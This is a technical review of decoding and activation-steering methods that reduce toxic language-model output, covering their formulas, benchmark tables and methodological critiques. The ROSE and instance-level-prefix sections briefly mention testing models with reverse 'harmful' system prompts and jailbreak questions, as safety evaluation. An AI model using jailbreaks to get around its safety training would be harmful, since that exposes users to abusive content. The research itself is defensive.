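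Esiobu and colleagues conclude that self-debiasing suits smaller models and prompting suits larger ones. They suggest that larger models adjust their output to a prompt better and are harder to manipulate by reweighting words. This is plausible, but two models are weak evidence for a rule about size. BlenderBot 3 was also trained on different text from GPT-2, and Esiobu and colleagues used looser sampling settings for it in the benchmark runs. They generated self-debiased text one prompt at a time because the method was hard to run in parallel, and they used only a tenth of the prompts for some of the BlenderBot 3 results.

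### PREADD: comparing ratios

Other researchers kept the contrast between two prompts but changed the formula. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, work with ratios of probabilities, where self-debiasing uses differences:

$$\tilde{P}(w) \propto P(w \mid \text{prompt})^{1-\alpha}\; P(w \mid \text{prefix} + \text{prompt})^{\alpha}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the direction and strength of the control. At $\alpha$ = 1, the formula is ordinary prompting with the prefix. To reduce toxicity, Pei and colleagues use $\alpha$ = −1, which multiplies each word's ordinary probability by $P(w \mid \text{prompt}) / P(w \mid \text{prefix} + \text{prompt})$. This closely resembles DExperts, but uses the same model with a toxic prefix in place of the separately trained anti-expert.

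The change matters most for rare words. Suppose again that the prefix raises a rare word's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 and a common word's from 0.20 to 0.28. PREADD multiplies the rare word's probability by 0.10 and the common word's by 0.71. Self-debiasing at $\lambda$ = 10 multiplies them by 0.91 and 0.45, so it reduces the common word's probability by the larger factor. PREADD also raises the probability of words that the prefix made less likely, whereas self-debiasing leaves them alone. Pei and colleagues report that when $\alpha$ exceeds about 2.5 in either direction, PREADD can give nonsensical words so much probability that the text becomes incoherent.

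The test used OPT-6.7B, a base model from Meta, with 1,000 random prompts and the 1,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The figures are average Perspective scores across the continuations, not maximums.

| Method, OPT-6.7B | Random prompts | Most toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.152 | 0.375 |
| Instruction not to be toxic | 0.200 | 0.441 |
| FUDGE (trained classifier) | 0.128 | 0.355 |
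| PREADD, one written prefix | 0.134 | 0.299 |
| PREADD, prefix chosen for each prompt | 0.122 | 0.326 |

With the written prefix, PREADD reduced average toxicity by 20% on the most toxic prompts, more than FUDGE did with a small classifier trained on RealToxicityPrompts labels. Human raters called 43.8% of its continuations toxic, compared with 56.0% for the untreated model, and judged slightly fewer of them fluent (56.5% against 61.5%). The version that chooses a prefix for each prompt draws on a bank of sentences selected for their high toxicity scores, so it relies partly on an external judge. Pei and colleagues did not include self-debiasing among their three baselines, so these averages don't show whether its formula or PREADD's is better.

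Their results do support inducing toxicity and subtracting it, rather than instructing the model to avoid it. The plain instruction, a negated version of the written prefix, made the output more toxic on both sets of prompts. In *UniDetox*, a safety instruction had only a limited effect on OPT-6.7B and failed to detoxify Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, all base models. But the case for the indirect method is weaker for models that follow instructions well, as text-davinci-003 did for Morabito and colleagues.

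### ROSE: reverse prompts for instruction-tuned models

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, applied the contrast to models that already follow instructions. Such models often receive a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question. ROSE runs the model once with a system prompt that asks for safe and respectful answers, and once with a reverse prompt that asks for harmful ones. It then subtracts part of the second set of logits from the first:

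$$\tilde{P} = \text{softmax}\left(z^{\text{safe}} - \alpha\, z^{\text{reverse}}\right)$$

The program picks the word with the highest result, adds it to both inputs, and repeats the step. Zhong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for written answers and 0.7 for multiple-choice questions.

The tests of ROSE measured safety, which includes topics such as illegal activities and privacy, so the gains are not directly comparable with reductions in toxicity. ROSE raised the safety scores that ChatGPT gave to the Alpaca models' written answers by up to 14 percentage points. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, average accuracy rose for all ten models in both Chinese and English, but only by 0.4 to 3.7 points. On the questions about offensiveness, which come closest to toxicity, accuracy rose in 15 of the 20 comparisons and fell in four.

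Zhong and colleagues also replaced the reverse prompt with a nonsense passage about a juggler. Alpaca-7B's average on the multiple-choice tests rose from 61.8% to 62.6% with the nonsense prompt and to 63.6% with the reverse prompt. The nonsense prompt therefore produced over two-fifths of the gain without mentioning harm, much as random letters had achieved half of self-debiasing's effect. Using no system prompt for the contrast lowered the average to 60.0%.

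On CValues, another multiple-choice test of safety, the benefit was smallest for the two models already trained on human feedback. Alpaca-7B improved from 68.8% to 72.5%, while Qwen-chat-7B went from 89.19% to 89.25%. A high starting score leaves less room for improvement. Safety training may also teach a model to ignore reverse prompts, which would leave little harmful behaviour to subtract. Zhong and colleagues found that ROSE helps more when the reverse prompt does more damage to the model's answers. But such training doesn't always limit the benefit. InternLM-chat-7B, also trained on human feedback, had the largest average gain on SafetyBench, 3.7 points in Chinese. ROSE also improved the answers of the safety-trained model LLaMA2-chat when the questions came with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around that training.

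## Steering away from induced toxicity: the infected copy (2022) and toxification reversal (2023)

Self-debiasing, PREADD and ROSE all use a prompt to induce toxic or harmful predictions, then correct the next-word probabilities. Two other methods also induce toxicity but use it differently. Xu and colleagues collected toxic text that GPT-2 wrote and trained a second model on it. Leong and colleagues kept the toxic prefix but applied the correction inside the network, before the model computes any probabilities.

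### Infecting a copy of GPT-2

Xu and colleagues first measured when GPT-2 Large writes toxic text. They used 5,000 creative writing prompts from WritingPrompts and the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. They generated up to 200 tokens for each prompt and averaged the Perspective scores.

After the story ideas, GPT-2's output had an average toxicity score of about 0.21, compared with 0.133 for a sample of its training text. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-2 spreading its probability a little more evenly than the training text does, so that random sampling picks unlikely words too often, including toxic ones. After toxic prompts, however, toxic words were among the most likely, so restricting sampling to likely words didn't help, and beam search made the output more toxic. Beam search may therefore have raised the untreated model's score in the 2021 test of self-debiasing,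 which used it on provocative prompts.

For their method, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on about 130,000 texts that GPT-2 had written after the toxic prompts in these experiments. The resulting "infected" copy wrote toxic text even after harmless prompts, with an average toxicity score of 0.592 on the story ideas.

To write less toxic text, a program runs GPT-2 Large and the infected copy side by side. It keeps the $k$ words that GPT-2 Large finds likeliest, a set called $V^{(k)}$, and draws the next word from them with probability

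$$P'(w) = \frac{e^{\alpha u_w - v_w}}{\sum_{c \in V^{(k)}} e^{\alpha u_c - v_c}}$$

Here $u$ stands for the logits of GPT-2 Large and $v$ for those of the infected copy. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0 in all their experiments to get the strongest effect. GPT-2 Large's probabilities then determine only which words are candidates, and the chance of picking a candidate is inversely proportional to its probability under the infected copy.

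An invented example with three candidates shows how drastic this is. The last column uses the same formula with $\alpha$ = 2, a setting Xu and colleagues did not try.

| Candidate | Probability, GPT-2 Large | Probability, infected copy | Ordinary chance among the three | Chance at α = 0 | Chance at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common harmless word | 0.50 | 0.40 | 81% | 2% | 89% |
| Insult | 0.10 | 0.25 | 16% | 4% | 6% |
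| Rare harmless word | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3% | 94% | 6% |

At $\alpha$ = 0 the insult becomes rare, but so does the common harmless word, because toxic text also contains ordinary words. The rule ignores whether the infected copy gives a word a higher probability than GPT-2 Large does. If the two models' probabilities were identical, the rule would reverse the ranking of the candidates. At $\alpha$ = 2 it would leave the probabilities unchanged in that case, and would penalise only words that the infection had made more likely. This would be PREADD's formula with an infected copy in place of the toxic prefix.

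### Large reductions, thin checks on quality

Xu and colleagues compared their method with PPLM, which uses a classifier to change the model's activations before each word. The toxicity figures below are average Perspective scores multiplied by 100. Diversity measures how many of the words and word pairs in the output are distinct, so higher values mean less repetition.

| GPT-2 Large, k = 10 | Toxicity, story prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Diversity, story prompts | Diversity, toxic prompts | Seconds per token |
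|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 21.56 | 49.17 | 54.05 | 61.74 | 0.043 |
| PPLM | 18.70 | 46.02 | 13.20 | 18.83 | 0.330 |
| Infected copy | 13.97 | 26.09 | 82.69 | 80.57 | 0.061 |

Average toxicity fell by 35% on story prompts, to about the level of GPT-2's training text, and by 47% on toxic prompts. The results for $k$ = 20 and $k$ = 40 were similar.

Another test used adversarial triggers, nonsensical strings of words that can set off toxic output from GPT-2. The untreated model produced 318 toxic texts out of 500. Using the infected copy reduced this to 23. PPLM did no better, also producing 23, even though it had access to the classifier that judged the outputs.

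The method also worked in reverse. When the program favoured words that the infected copy found likely, the score on toxic prompts rose from 49.17 to 57.99, so the copy did learn to prefer toxic words. This doesn't show how much of the detoxification came from that preference, because toxic words are often the most likely ones after toxic prompts, and any rule that favours less likely words would avoid some of them. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with an ordinary small GPT-2 in place of the infected one, which would have separated the two effects.

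Xu and colleagues also measured quality only by diversity, which is a poor measure here because a rule that favours less likely words will tend to raise diversity whether or not the text makes sense. Random words would score very well. They report no perplexity for the treated text, and they left out human evaluation because they did not want to expose annotators to highly toxic material.

Another weakness of the result on toxic prompts is that Xu and colleagues tested on the same 5,000 prompts that had produced the infected copy's training texts, about 26 per prompt. The copy had therefore already been trained on typical toxic continuations of the test prompts. The reduction was smaller on the story prompts, which don't have this problem.

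Nobody labelled the 130,000 texts, but the method still relies on an outside judge, because Xu and colleagues picked the toxic prompts by their Perspective scores. Choosing prompts this way filtered the texts only crudely. The texts that GPT-2 wrote after those prompts had an average toxicity score slightly under 0.5, so the infected copy must have learned from many harmless texts as well.

### Fewer mentions of minority groups

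Critics had warned that detoxification can make a model avoid mentioning minority groups altogether. Xu and colleagues checked this by counting outputs that contained any word from a list of terms for such groups.

| GPT-2 Large | Mentions, story prompts | Mentions, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.030% | 0.151% |
| PPLM | 0.000% | 0.048% |
| Infected copy | 0.014% | 0.082% |

Mentions fell by roughly half with the infected copy and by more with PPLM, probably because abusive web text often names the groups it attacks. The infected copy learns to associate these names with abuse, so the program avoids them even where they would be harmless. Some of the lost mentions were presumably abusive, so not all of the drop is harmful.

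The percentages are very small. If they refer to the usual 5,000 outputs per setting, each represents fewer than ten texts. The halving is consistent with the critics' concern, but it is too uncertain to measure the harm.

### How toxification reversal works

Leong and colleagues wanted to detoxify a model without any training. Their method, toxification reversal, relies on how information moves through a transformer, the type of network that GPT-2 and most later language models use.

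A transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are and takes a weighted average of their information. Leong and colleagues call this average the head's contextualised value vector. The layer combines the results from its heads and adds them to the token's own vector. When a prompt starts with "The following text is toxic", the heads carry information from those words to the last token, where the model predicts the next word.

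For every new word, the program runs the model twice. In the first run it processes two versions of the text side by side, one with a negative prefix that describes the text as toxic and one with a positive prefix that describes it as polite. It records the value vector $v$ of every head at the last token and takes the difference:

$$\Delta v = v^{-} - v^{+}$$

The toxification direction is the change in an attention head's output when the prefix switches from polite to toxic. The method also works if the comparison text has no prefix, but Leong and colleagues got better results with a polite prefix.

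In the second run the model processes the original text without a prefix, and the program subtracts the difference from each head's value vector:

$$v^{\text{new}} = v - \lambda_{\text{norm}}^{\alpha}\,\lambda_{\text{sim}}^{\beta}\,\Delta v$$

Two scaling factors make the correction stronger for some heads than for others:

$$\lambda_{\text{norm}} = 1 + \lVert \Delta v \rVert, \qquad \lambda_{\text{sim}} = 1 + \max\{0,\ \cos(v, v^{-}_{\text{prefix}})\}$$

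The factor $\lambda_{\text{norm}}$ grows with the length of the difference, because a head that reacts strongly to the toxic prefix is assumed to contribute more to toxic output. The factor $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ compares the head's current vector with its vector at the end of the negative prefix. The correction increases when the two point in similar directions, since the text may already be turning toxic. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how strongly these factors affect the correction.

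Finally, the program rescales the new vectors so that their total length across all heads in a layer is the same as before. This keeps them close to the values the next part of the network normally receives.

For example, suppose a head's vector has only two numbers, $v$ = (3, 4), the difference $\Delta v$ is (0, 1), and the cosine is 0.5. With Leong and colleagues' exponents, $\alpha$ = 0.4 and $\beta$ = 0.6, the factors multiply to $2^{0.4} \times 1.5^{0.6} \approx 1.68$. Subtracting $1.68\,\Delta v$ from $v$ gives (3, 2.32). If this were the layer's only head, rescaling to the original length of 5 would give about (3.96, 3.06). The result is as long as the original vector but points less in the toxic direction.

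The program changes only the vectors at the last token, because altering the earlier ones could pull the continuation away from the prompt.

Self-debiasing makes a similar comparison, but applies it to word probabilities and can only lower them before rescaling. Toxification reversal changes what the model computes, so it can affect every word's probability in either direction. It also needs access to the model's internal vectors, which companies usually don't provide when they offer a model only through an online service. The infected copy needs only the most likely next words and their scores.

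Toxification reversal finds its direction without labelled examples. An outside judge still had some influence on the settings, because Leong and colleagues tried several exponents and chose the pair that best balanced toxicity against fluency.

### Results on GPT2-Large

The table compares toxification reversal with the two methods that use trained helper models, DExperts and GeDi. The parameter counts include the helpers.

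| GPT2-Large | Parameters (millions) | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 774 | 0.457 | 11.3 | 0.759 | 11.9 |
| Toxification reversal | 774 | 0.329 | 13.1 | 0.607 | 13.8 |
| GeDi | 1,129 | 0.387 | 38.2 | 0.430 | 47.4 |
| DExperts | 2,322 | 0.292 | 12.6 | 0.492 | 13.6 |

Toxification reversal lowered expected maximum toxicity by 28% on non-toxic prompts and 20% on toxic ones. These reductions were only slightly better than those from self-debiasing at its strongest setting in the same test, but toxification reversal raised perplexity by only about 16%, far less than self-debiasing did.

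Toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, fell from 38.2% to 17.5% on non-toxic prompts and from 84.2% to 62.5% on toxic ones. As with self-debiasing, this measure makes the improvement look small. If all prompts within each group were equally likely to produce toxic text, the share of individual continuations that are toxic would have fallen by about 60% and 46%, respectively.

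DExperts did better on every figure in the table. Leong and colleagues argue that the toxicity scores probably overstate how well DExperts and GeDi reduce toxicity. Both methods use models trained to recognise toxicity, which may learn the same patterns as the automatic scorer and miss the same toxic text. When Leong and colleagues read the outputs themselves, they found that the scorer more often rated toxic text as harmless if it came from DExperts or GeDi.

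Three graduate students then compared continuations, using 50 samples for each pair of methods. They judged the text from toxification reversal less toxic than the text from DExperts in 18.8% of cases and more toxic in 9.4%, with ties in 71.8%. Compared with text from self-debiasing, they judged it less toxic in 25.6% of cases and more toxic in 10.1%, and more coherent in 52.7% and less coherent in 18.6%.

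This is weak support for the claim about DExperts. The percentages are consistent with 22 judgements against 11, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The students also agreed with one another only a little more than chance would predict (Fleiss's kappa was 0.244, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Since most single continuations are harmless with either method, a convincing test would need many more samples. Still, the comparison suggests that readers may not notice DExperts' lead in the automatic scores.

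Leong and colleagues also switched off the correction in the lowest layers, the highest layers, or four neighbouring layers at a time, and found that the middle-to-upper layers mattered most. In *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with a related method on the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. Layers 15 to 18 were important, and the lower layers contributed less.

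### Retests on harder prompts and larger models

Later teams compared their own methods with toxification reversal. In *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used an equal mix of toxic and non-toxic prompts and tested GPT2-Large and three base models with about seven billion parameters each. In *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, the published version of their 2024 paper, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT2-Large and the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts.

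| Test | Model | Expected maximum toxicity, untreated | With reversal | Perplexity, untreated | With reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leong and colleagues, toxic prompts | GPT2-Large | 0.759 | 0.607 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Li and colleagues, mixed prompts | GPT2-Large | 0.557 | 0.360 | 27.3 | 40.7 |
| Li and colleagues, mixed prompts | Llama-2-7B | 0.539 | 0.413 | 17.7 | 84.0 |
| Li and colleagues, mixed prompts | OPT-6.7B | 0.622 | 0.559 | 16.1 | 75.0 |
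| Li and colleagues, mixed prompts | MPT-7B | 0.506 | 0.386 | 14.0 | 84.7 |
| Ko and colleagues, challenging subset | GPT2-Large | 0.883 | 0.773 | 6.9 | 45.8 |

Toxicity fell in every test, but the increase in perplexity, small in the original test, was much larger in the retests. Perplexity rose four- to sixfold on the larger models and almost sevenfold in Ko and colleagues' test. Their own method, SASA, produced far less toxic text with about a third of the perplexity.

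In the same test, self-debiasing did much better than toxification reversal, the opposite of the 2023 result. The change in ranking seems to have more to do with self-debiasing. At its mildest setting, $\lambda$ = 10, it cut toxicity probability from 97.6% to 39.4%, far more than the same setting had achieved in the earlier tests. Toxification reversal lowered toxicity probability to 88.3%. By the same rough calculation as before, that could mean 41% fewer toxic continuations, close to the 46% in the original test. The perplexity of 45.8 is harder to reconcile with the earlier figures.

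Li and colleagues suggest that toxification reversal suits small models such as GPT2-Large and adapts badly to larger ones. The formula may explain why. Both scaling factors are at least 1, so with positive exponents the program always subtracts at least the whole difference between the toxic and polite versions. One factor also depends on the absolute length of that difference, which may vary between models, so exponents that suit GPT2-Large could overcorrect in others.

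Tuning the exponents may help. Yi and colleagues lowered them to 0.1 and 0.2 when they ran their own related method on Llama models. In their tests, toxification reversal raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity only from 8.3 to 10.5, although they used different prompts. It also cut toxicity by 22%, about as much as in Li and colleagues' test.

DExperts has also given uneven results. Its perplexity on non-toxic prompts was 12.6 in Leong and colleagues' comparison but 74.4 in Li and colleagues', where toxification reversal scored 40.7. In the *UniDetox* tests, it performed poorly on OPT-6.7B and better on other models.

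### Prefixes that the model writes itself

Toxification reversal uses the same negative prefix for every prompt. Yi and colleagues reasoned that the prefix should match the kind of toxicity each prompt may lead to, such as threats or insults. They therefore had the model write its own prefixes and used self-diagnosis to choose among them.

The model writes several continuations of a prompt, then answers the 2021 Yes/No question about each one for six attributes, with insults in place of severe toxicity. The continuation with the highest probability of "Yes" for an attribute becomes that attribute's negative prefix. The continuation the model rates least toxic becomes the positive prefix.

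Each of the six negative prefixes gives its own toxification direction. Adding these vectors together damages the text, so the program merges them another way. It first sets all but the largest entries in each vector to zero. At each position, it then adds up the remaining values and keeps the largest one that has the same sign as the sum. If three vectors have 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 at some position, the merged vector gets 0.4.

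| GPT2-Large, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.762 | 85.8% | 13.0 |
| Toxification reversal | 0.607 | 62.6% | 15.2 |
| Instance-level prefixes | 0.526 | 51.9% | 22.9 |

The new prefixes lowered toxicity more than toxification reversal did, though only slightly on non-toxic prompts (0.308 against 0.329). Their text had 50% higher perplexity and was more repetitive, but human evaluators found it more fluent.

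Self-diagnosis contributed less than the design suggests. Toxicity fell from 0.785 to 0.582 when Yi and colleagues picked six of the model's continuations at random as negative prefixes, and to 0.521 when self-diagnosis chose them. Random choice therefore gave about three-quarters of the reduction. A random continuation of a toxic prompt may also be toxic, so the prefixes in this test were not neutral.

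The evidence that GPT2-Large can diagnose its own continuations is also weaker than its accuracy suggests. Yi and colleagues report accuracies of 88% to 98% on toxic prompts, but the correlations between the model's answers and the reference scores were only 0.01 to 0.18. Accuracy was probably high because most continuations lack any given attribute, so a model that always answered "No" would usually be right. The 2021 test avoided this problem by using equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring texts.

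Yi and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which a reply is toxic only because of the question. "Yes, this is common sense" is harmless by itself, but not when the question is whether disabled people are a burden. They used 526 questions with jailbreaks, and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to classify each question and reply together.

| Share of replies judged toxic in context | Untreated | Toxification reversal | Instance-level prefixes |
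|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.4% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 50.2% | 35.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 27.6% | 32.4% | 28.8% |

The methods helped Vicuna, an instruction-tuned model, but made the safety-trained Llama-2-chat slightly worse by this measure. When only the replies were scored, both methods seemed to improve all three models. Yi and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard's scores depend partly on style. They also note that Llama-2-chat's self-diagnosis matched Llama Guard's judgement on general toxicity only 37% of the time, so the program may have chosen the wrong texts as prefixes.

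### DeStein: computing the direction in advance

Toxification reversal finds a new direction for every word, which made GPT2-Large 73% slower in Li and colleagues' measurements. Their own method, DeStein, computes one fixed direction for each attention head beforehand and slows the model by 14%.

To find the directions, GPT2-Large wrote 10,000 texts without any prompt. Li and colleagues kept the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic and asked GPT-4 to rewrite each one respectfully with the same meaning. They dropped pairs in which the model found one version much likelier than the other, because such pairs might differ in fluency as well as toxicity, and added short toxic and non-toxic cues to the rest. They ran a random selection of the pairs through the model and averaged the differences in each attention head's output $h$:

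$$z = \text{average of } \big(h(\text{non-toxic}) - h(\text{toxic})\big)$$

While the model writes, the program adds this vector to the head's output, with an overall strength $\alpha$ and a weight $a$ for each head:

$$h^{\text{new}} = h + a\,\alpha\,z$$

The weight is the accuracy of a simple classifier that distinguishes toxic from non-toxic texts using only that head's output. Heads whose output separates the two better get a stronger correction.

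| Model, mixed prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, untreated | With DeStein | Perplexity, untreated | With DeStein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.557 | 0.203 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.539 | 0.296 | 17.7 | 29.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.622 | 0.437 | 16.1 | 33.3 |
| MPT-7B | 0.506 | 0.291 | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.543 | 0.353 | 17.0 | 20.3 |

DeStein gave lower toxicity and perplexity than toxification reversal on every model where Li and colleagues tested both methods. On GPT2-Large, its toxicity was also lower than that of DExperts, which scored 0.270. In comparisons on Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 chose DeStein's output over toxification reversal's 71% of the time, and Google's Gemini did so 63% of the time. GPT-4 was not a neutral judge, because it had written the polite half of DeStein's training pairs.

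DeStein had some cost for other abilities. Llama-2-13B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 55.7% to 53.0%.

DeStein relies much more on outside judgement than toxification reversal does. Li and colleagues call its text pairs self-induced, and GPT2-Large generated the toxic half, but Perspective decided which texts were toxic and GPT-4 supplied the alternatives. The model contributes its toxic text and its internal representation of how the texts in a pair differ.

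Using the model's own text made a clear difference in a smaller test with 100 prompts. Toxicity rose from 0.203 to 0.327 when Li and colleagues replaced the model's pairs with pairs from ParaDetox, an existing collection of toxic sentences and neutral rewrites. It rose only to 0.216 when the toxic and non-toxic texts did not match in meaning, and only to 0.207 when every head had the same weight.

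## Reading toxicity from the model's internal representations: SASA (2025) and later decoding methods

Self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), the method of Ko and colleagues, uses a model's activations to estimate how toxic the text would be with each possible next word, then adjusts the words' probabilities. Toxification reversal and DeStein instead change the activations themselves while the model writes.

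### Drawing a boundary

SASA starts from the Jigsaw comments, about two million online comments that human annotators rated for toxicity from 0 to 1. Ko and colleagues counted a comment as non-toxic only if its rating was exactly 0. This gave them 1,401,758 non-toxic comments and 597,754 toxic ones, some of which were presumably very mild.

They ran every comment through the model they wanted to detoxify and kept the model's vector for the last token. The model computes the next token's logits from this vector, so it may carry some information about how the text will continue.

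Ko and colleagues treat the two groups of vectors as bell-shaped clouds (Gaussian distributions) with centres $\mu_1$ for non-toxic and $\mu_2$ for toxic text. Both clouds share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the vectors vary within a group. If these assumptions hold and both kinds of text are equally common, the best boundary between the clouds is flat, and two formulas give it directly:

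$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2}{2}$$

The margin of a text with vector $g$ is its distance from the boundary, positive on the non-toxic side and negative on the toxic side:

$$m = \frac{w^{T}(g - b)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

For example, suppose the vectors had only two numbers, which vary independently. The centres differ by 2 in the first number and 1 in the second, and the variances within each group are 4 and 1 respectively. Then $w$ = (0.25, 0.5). The second number gets twice the weight, even though the centres are closer together on it, because it varies less within each group.

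### Tilting the choice of words

At each step, the program appends each candidate word to the text and measures the resulting margin. To save time, it considers only the words that nucleus sampling would keep. A softmax converts the margins into scaled margins $\pi_i$, which sum to one.

The new probabilities $p_i$ should favour words with large margins but stay close to the model's original probabilities $q_i$. Ko and colleagues measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They maximise

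$$\sum_i p_i\,\pi_i \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering. The probabilities must sum to one, so the calculation needs a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero gives

$$\pi_i - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and therefore $p_i = q_i\, e^{\beta\pi_i}\, e^{\beta\lambda - 1}$. The last factor is the same for every word and only rescales the results, so

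$$p_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{\beta \pi_i}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\beta \pi_j}}$$

SASA multiplies each word's original probability by $e^{\beta\pi_i}$ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Given the learned boundary, this is the best way to choose one word at a time, but like self-debiasing, it can still pick a harmless-looking word that leads to a toxic sentence.

Ko and colleagues give the example of a hostile message that breaks off at "I wish you". Ordinary sampling gives "die" a probability of 0.03. "Die" has a lower margin than the 20 other candidates, and SASA reduces its probability to 0.003. If its scaled margin were close to zero and the other candidates each had a scaled margin of 0.05, a $\beta$ of about 47 would produce this drop.

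Ko and colleagues use values of $\beta$ up to 500. At that strength, a scaled margin 0.01 higher than another candidate's multiplies a word's relative probability by about 150, so the program will often pick the candidate furthest from the toxic side. This affects harmless words too and could make the 25 continuations of a prompt more alike. Expected maximum toxicity would then fall even if the average output were no less toxic. The published results include no diversity measure that could rule this out.

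### Comparison with an outside reward model

The main competing method in these tests is reward-augmented decoding (RAD), from Deng and Raffel (2023). They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the same Jigsaw comments to predict a comment's rating from any opening part of it. While a larger model writes, this reward model scores the text with each candidate word appended. RAD then multiplies each word's probability by $e^{\beta\rho}$, where the reward $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for less toxic text. SASA's formula has the same form but uses the scaled margin instead of an outside model's reward.

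The table shows both methods at $\beta$ = 500. AttaQ is a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers.

| Model and prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, untreated | RAD | SASA | Perplexity, untreated | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, non-toxic | 0.327 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| GPT2-Large, challenging subset | 0.883 | 0.383 | 0.267 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
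| Llama-2-7B, non-toxic | 0.323 | 0.143 | 0.101 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, challenging subset | 0.870 | 0.481 | 0.426 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, AttaQ | 0.468 | 0.264 | 0.142 | not given | 10.5 | 6.3 |

SASA reached lower toxicity in every row. On the challenging subset, however, Llama-2-7B's toxicity probability was still 44.7%, down from 97.4%.

Comparing the methods at the same $\beta$ is also slightly misleading, because scaled margins and rewards are on different scales. It is fairer to compare them at the same perplexity, and by that measure RAD does better on GPT2-Large. On non-toxic prompts, RAD reached 0.114 at a perplexity of 10.1, whereas SASA reached 0.191 at 10.2. On the challenging subset with Llama-2-7B, SASA was ahead at its strongest setting. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that SASA does not always offer the better trade-off.

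RAD may work less well on Llama models because its reward model splits text into the same tokens as GPT2-Large, while Llama splits it differently. Deng and Raffel suspect that this mismatch distorts the rewards. In their tests at $\beta$ = 100, RAD lowered expected maximum toxicity by 61% on GPT2-Large but by only 35% on the first LLaMA-7B. SASA avoids the problem because the same model writes the text and supplies the vectors.

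SASA was also faster than RAD in Ko and colleagues' measurements. A run with Llama-2-7B took 2.9 hours without detoxification, 3.1 with SASA and 5.6 with RAD. SASA used slightly more memory than RAD (17.3 against 16.7 gigabytes). However, Ko and colleagues had not optimised either method, and RAD is designed to reuse earlier computations. Deng and Raffel estimate that with such reuse, RAD adds only 3% to the computation for a 65-billion-parameter model, because its reward model is small.

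### Swear words that remain

SASA removed threats much more thoroughly than profanity. For Llama-2-7B on the challenging subset, the probability of threats fell from 0.308 to 0.024 and that of profanity from 0.929 to 0.380. RAD did about as well on profanity (0.392) but worse on threats (0.099).

In one of SASA's failures, the prompt ends with "don't give a" and the model completes it with a swear word. A likely reason is that SASA can only choose among the words nucleus sampling keeps, and after such a prompt nearly all of them may be swear words.

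Ko and colleagues therefore added a filter that forbids 403 words. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.426 to 0.178 and toxicity probability from 44.7% to 8.0%. But perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7, presumably because the program often had to use words to which the model gave a low probability.

### A retest at different temperatures

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran SASA and RAD on the challenging subset to compare them with their own method. They mostly used a temperature of 0.1. The logits are divided by the temperature before the softmax, so at 0.1 a word that was twice as likely as another becomes about 1,000 times as likely. They sampled three continuations per prompt at 0.1 and 25 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

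| Model and temperature | Expected maximum toxicity, untreated | SASA, β = 100 | RAD, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, 0.1 | 0.591 | 0.579 | 0.134 |
| Gemma 2-2B, 0.1 | 0.547 | 0.522 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 0.1 | 0.572 | 0.576 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.1 | 0.341 | 0.331 | 0.129 |
| GPT2-Large, 1 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.366 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1 | 0.589 | 0.558 | 0.481 |

SASA had almost no effect at the low temperature. Even at $\beta$ = 500, it clearly reduced toxicity only on Gemma, where it halved toxicity but more than tripled perplexity. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that the low temperature concentrates the probabilities on so few words that SASA's adjustment hardly shifts them.

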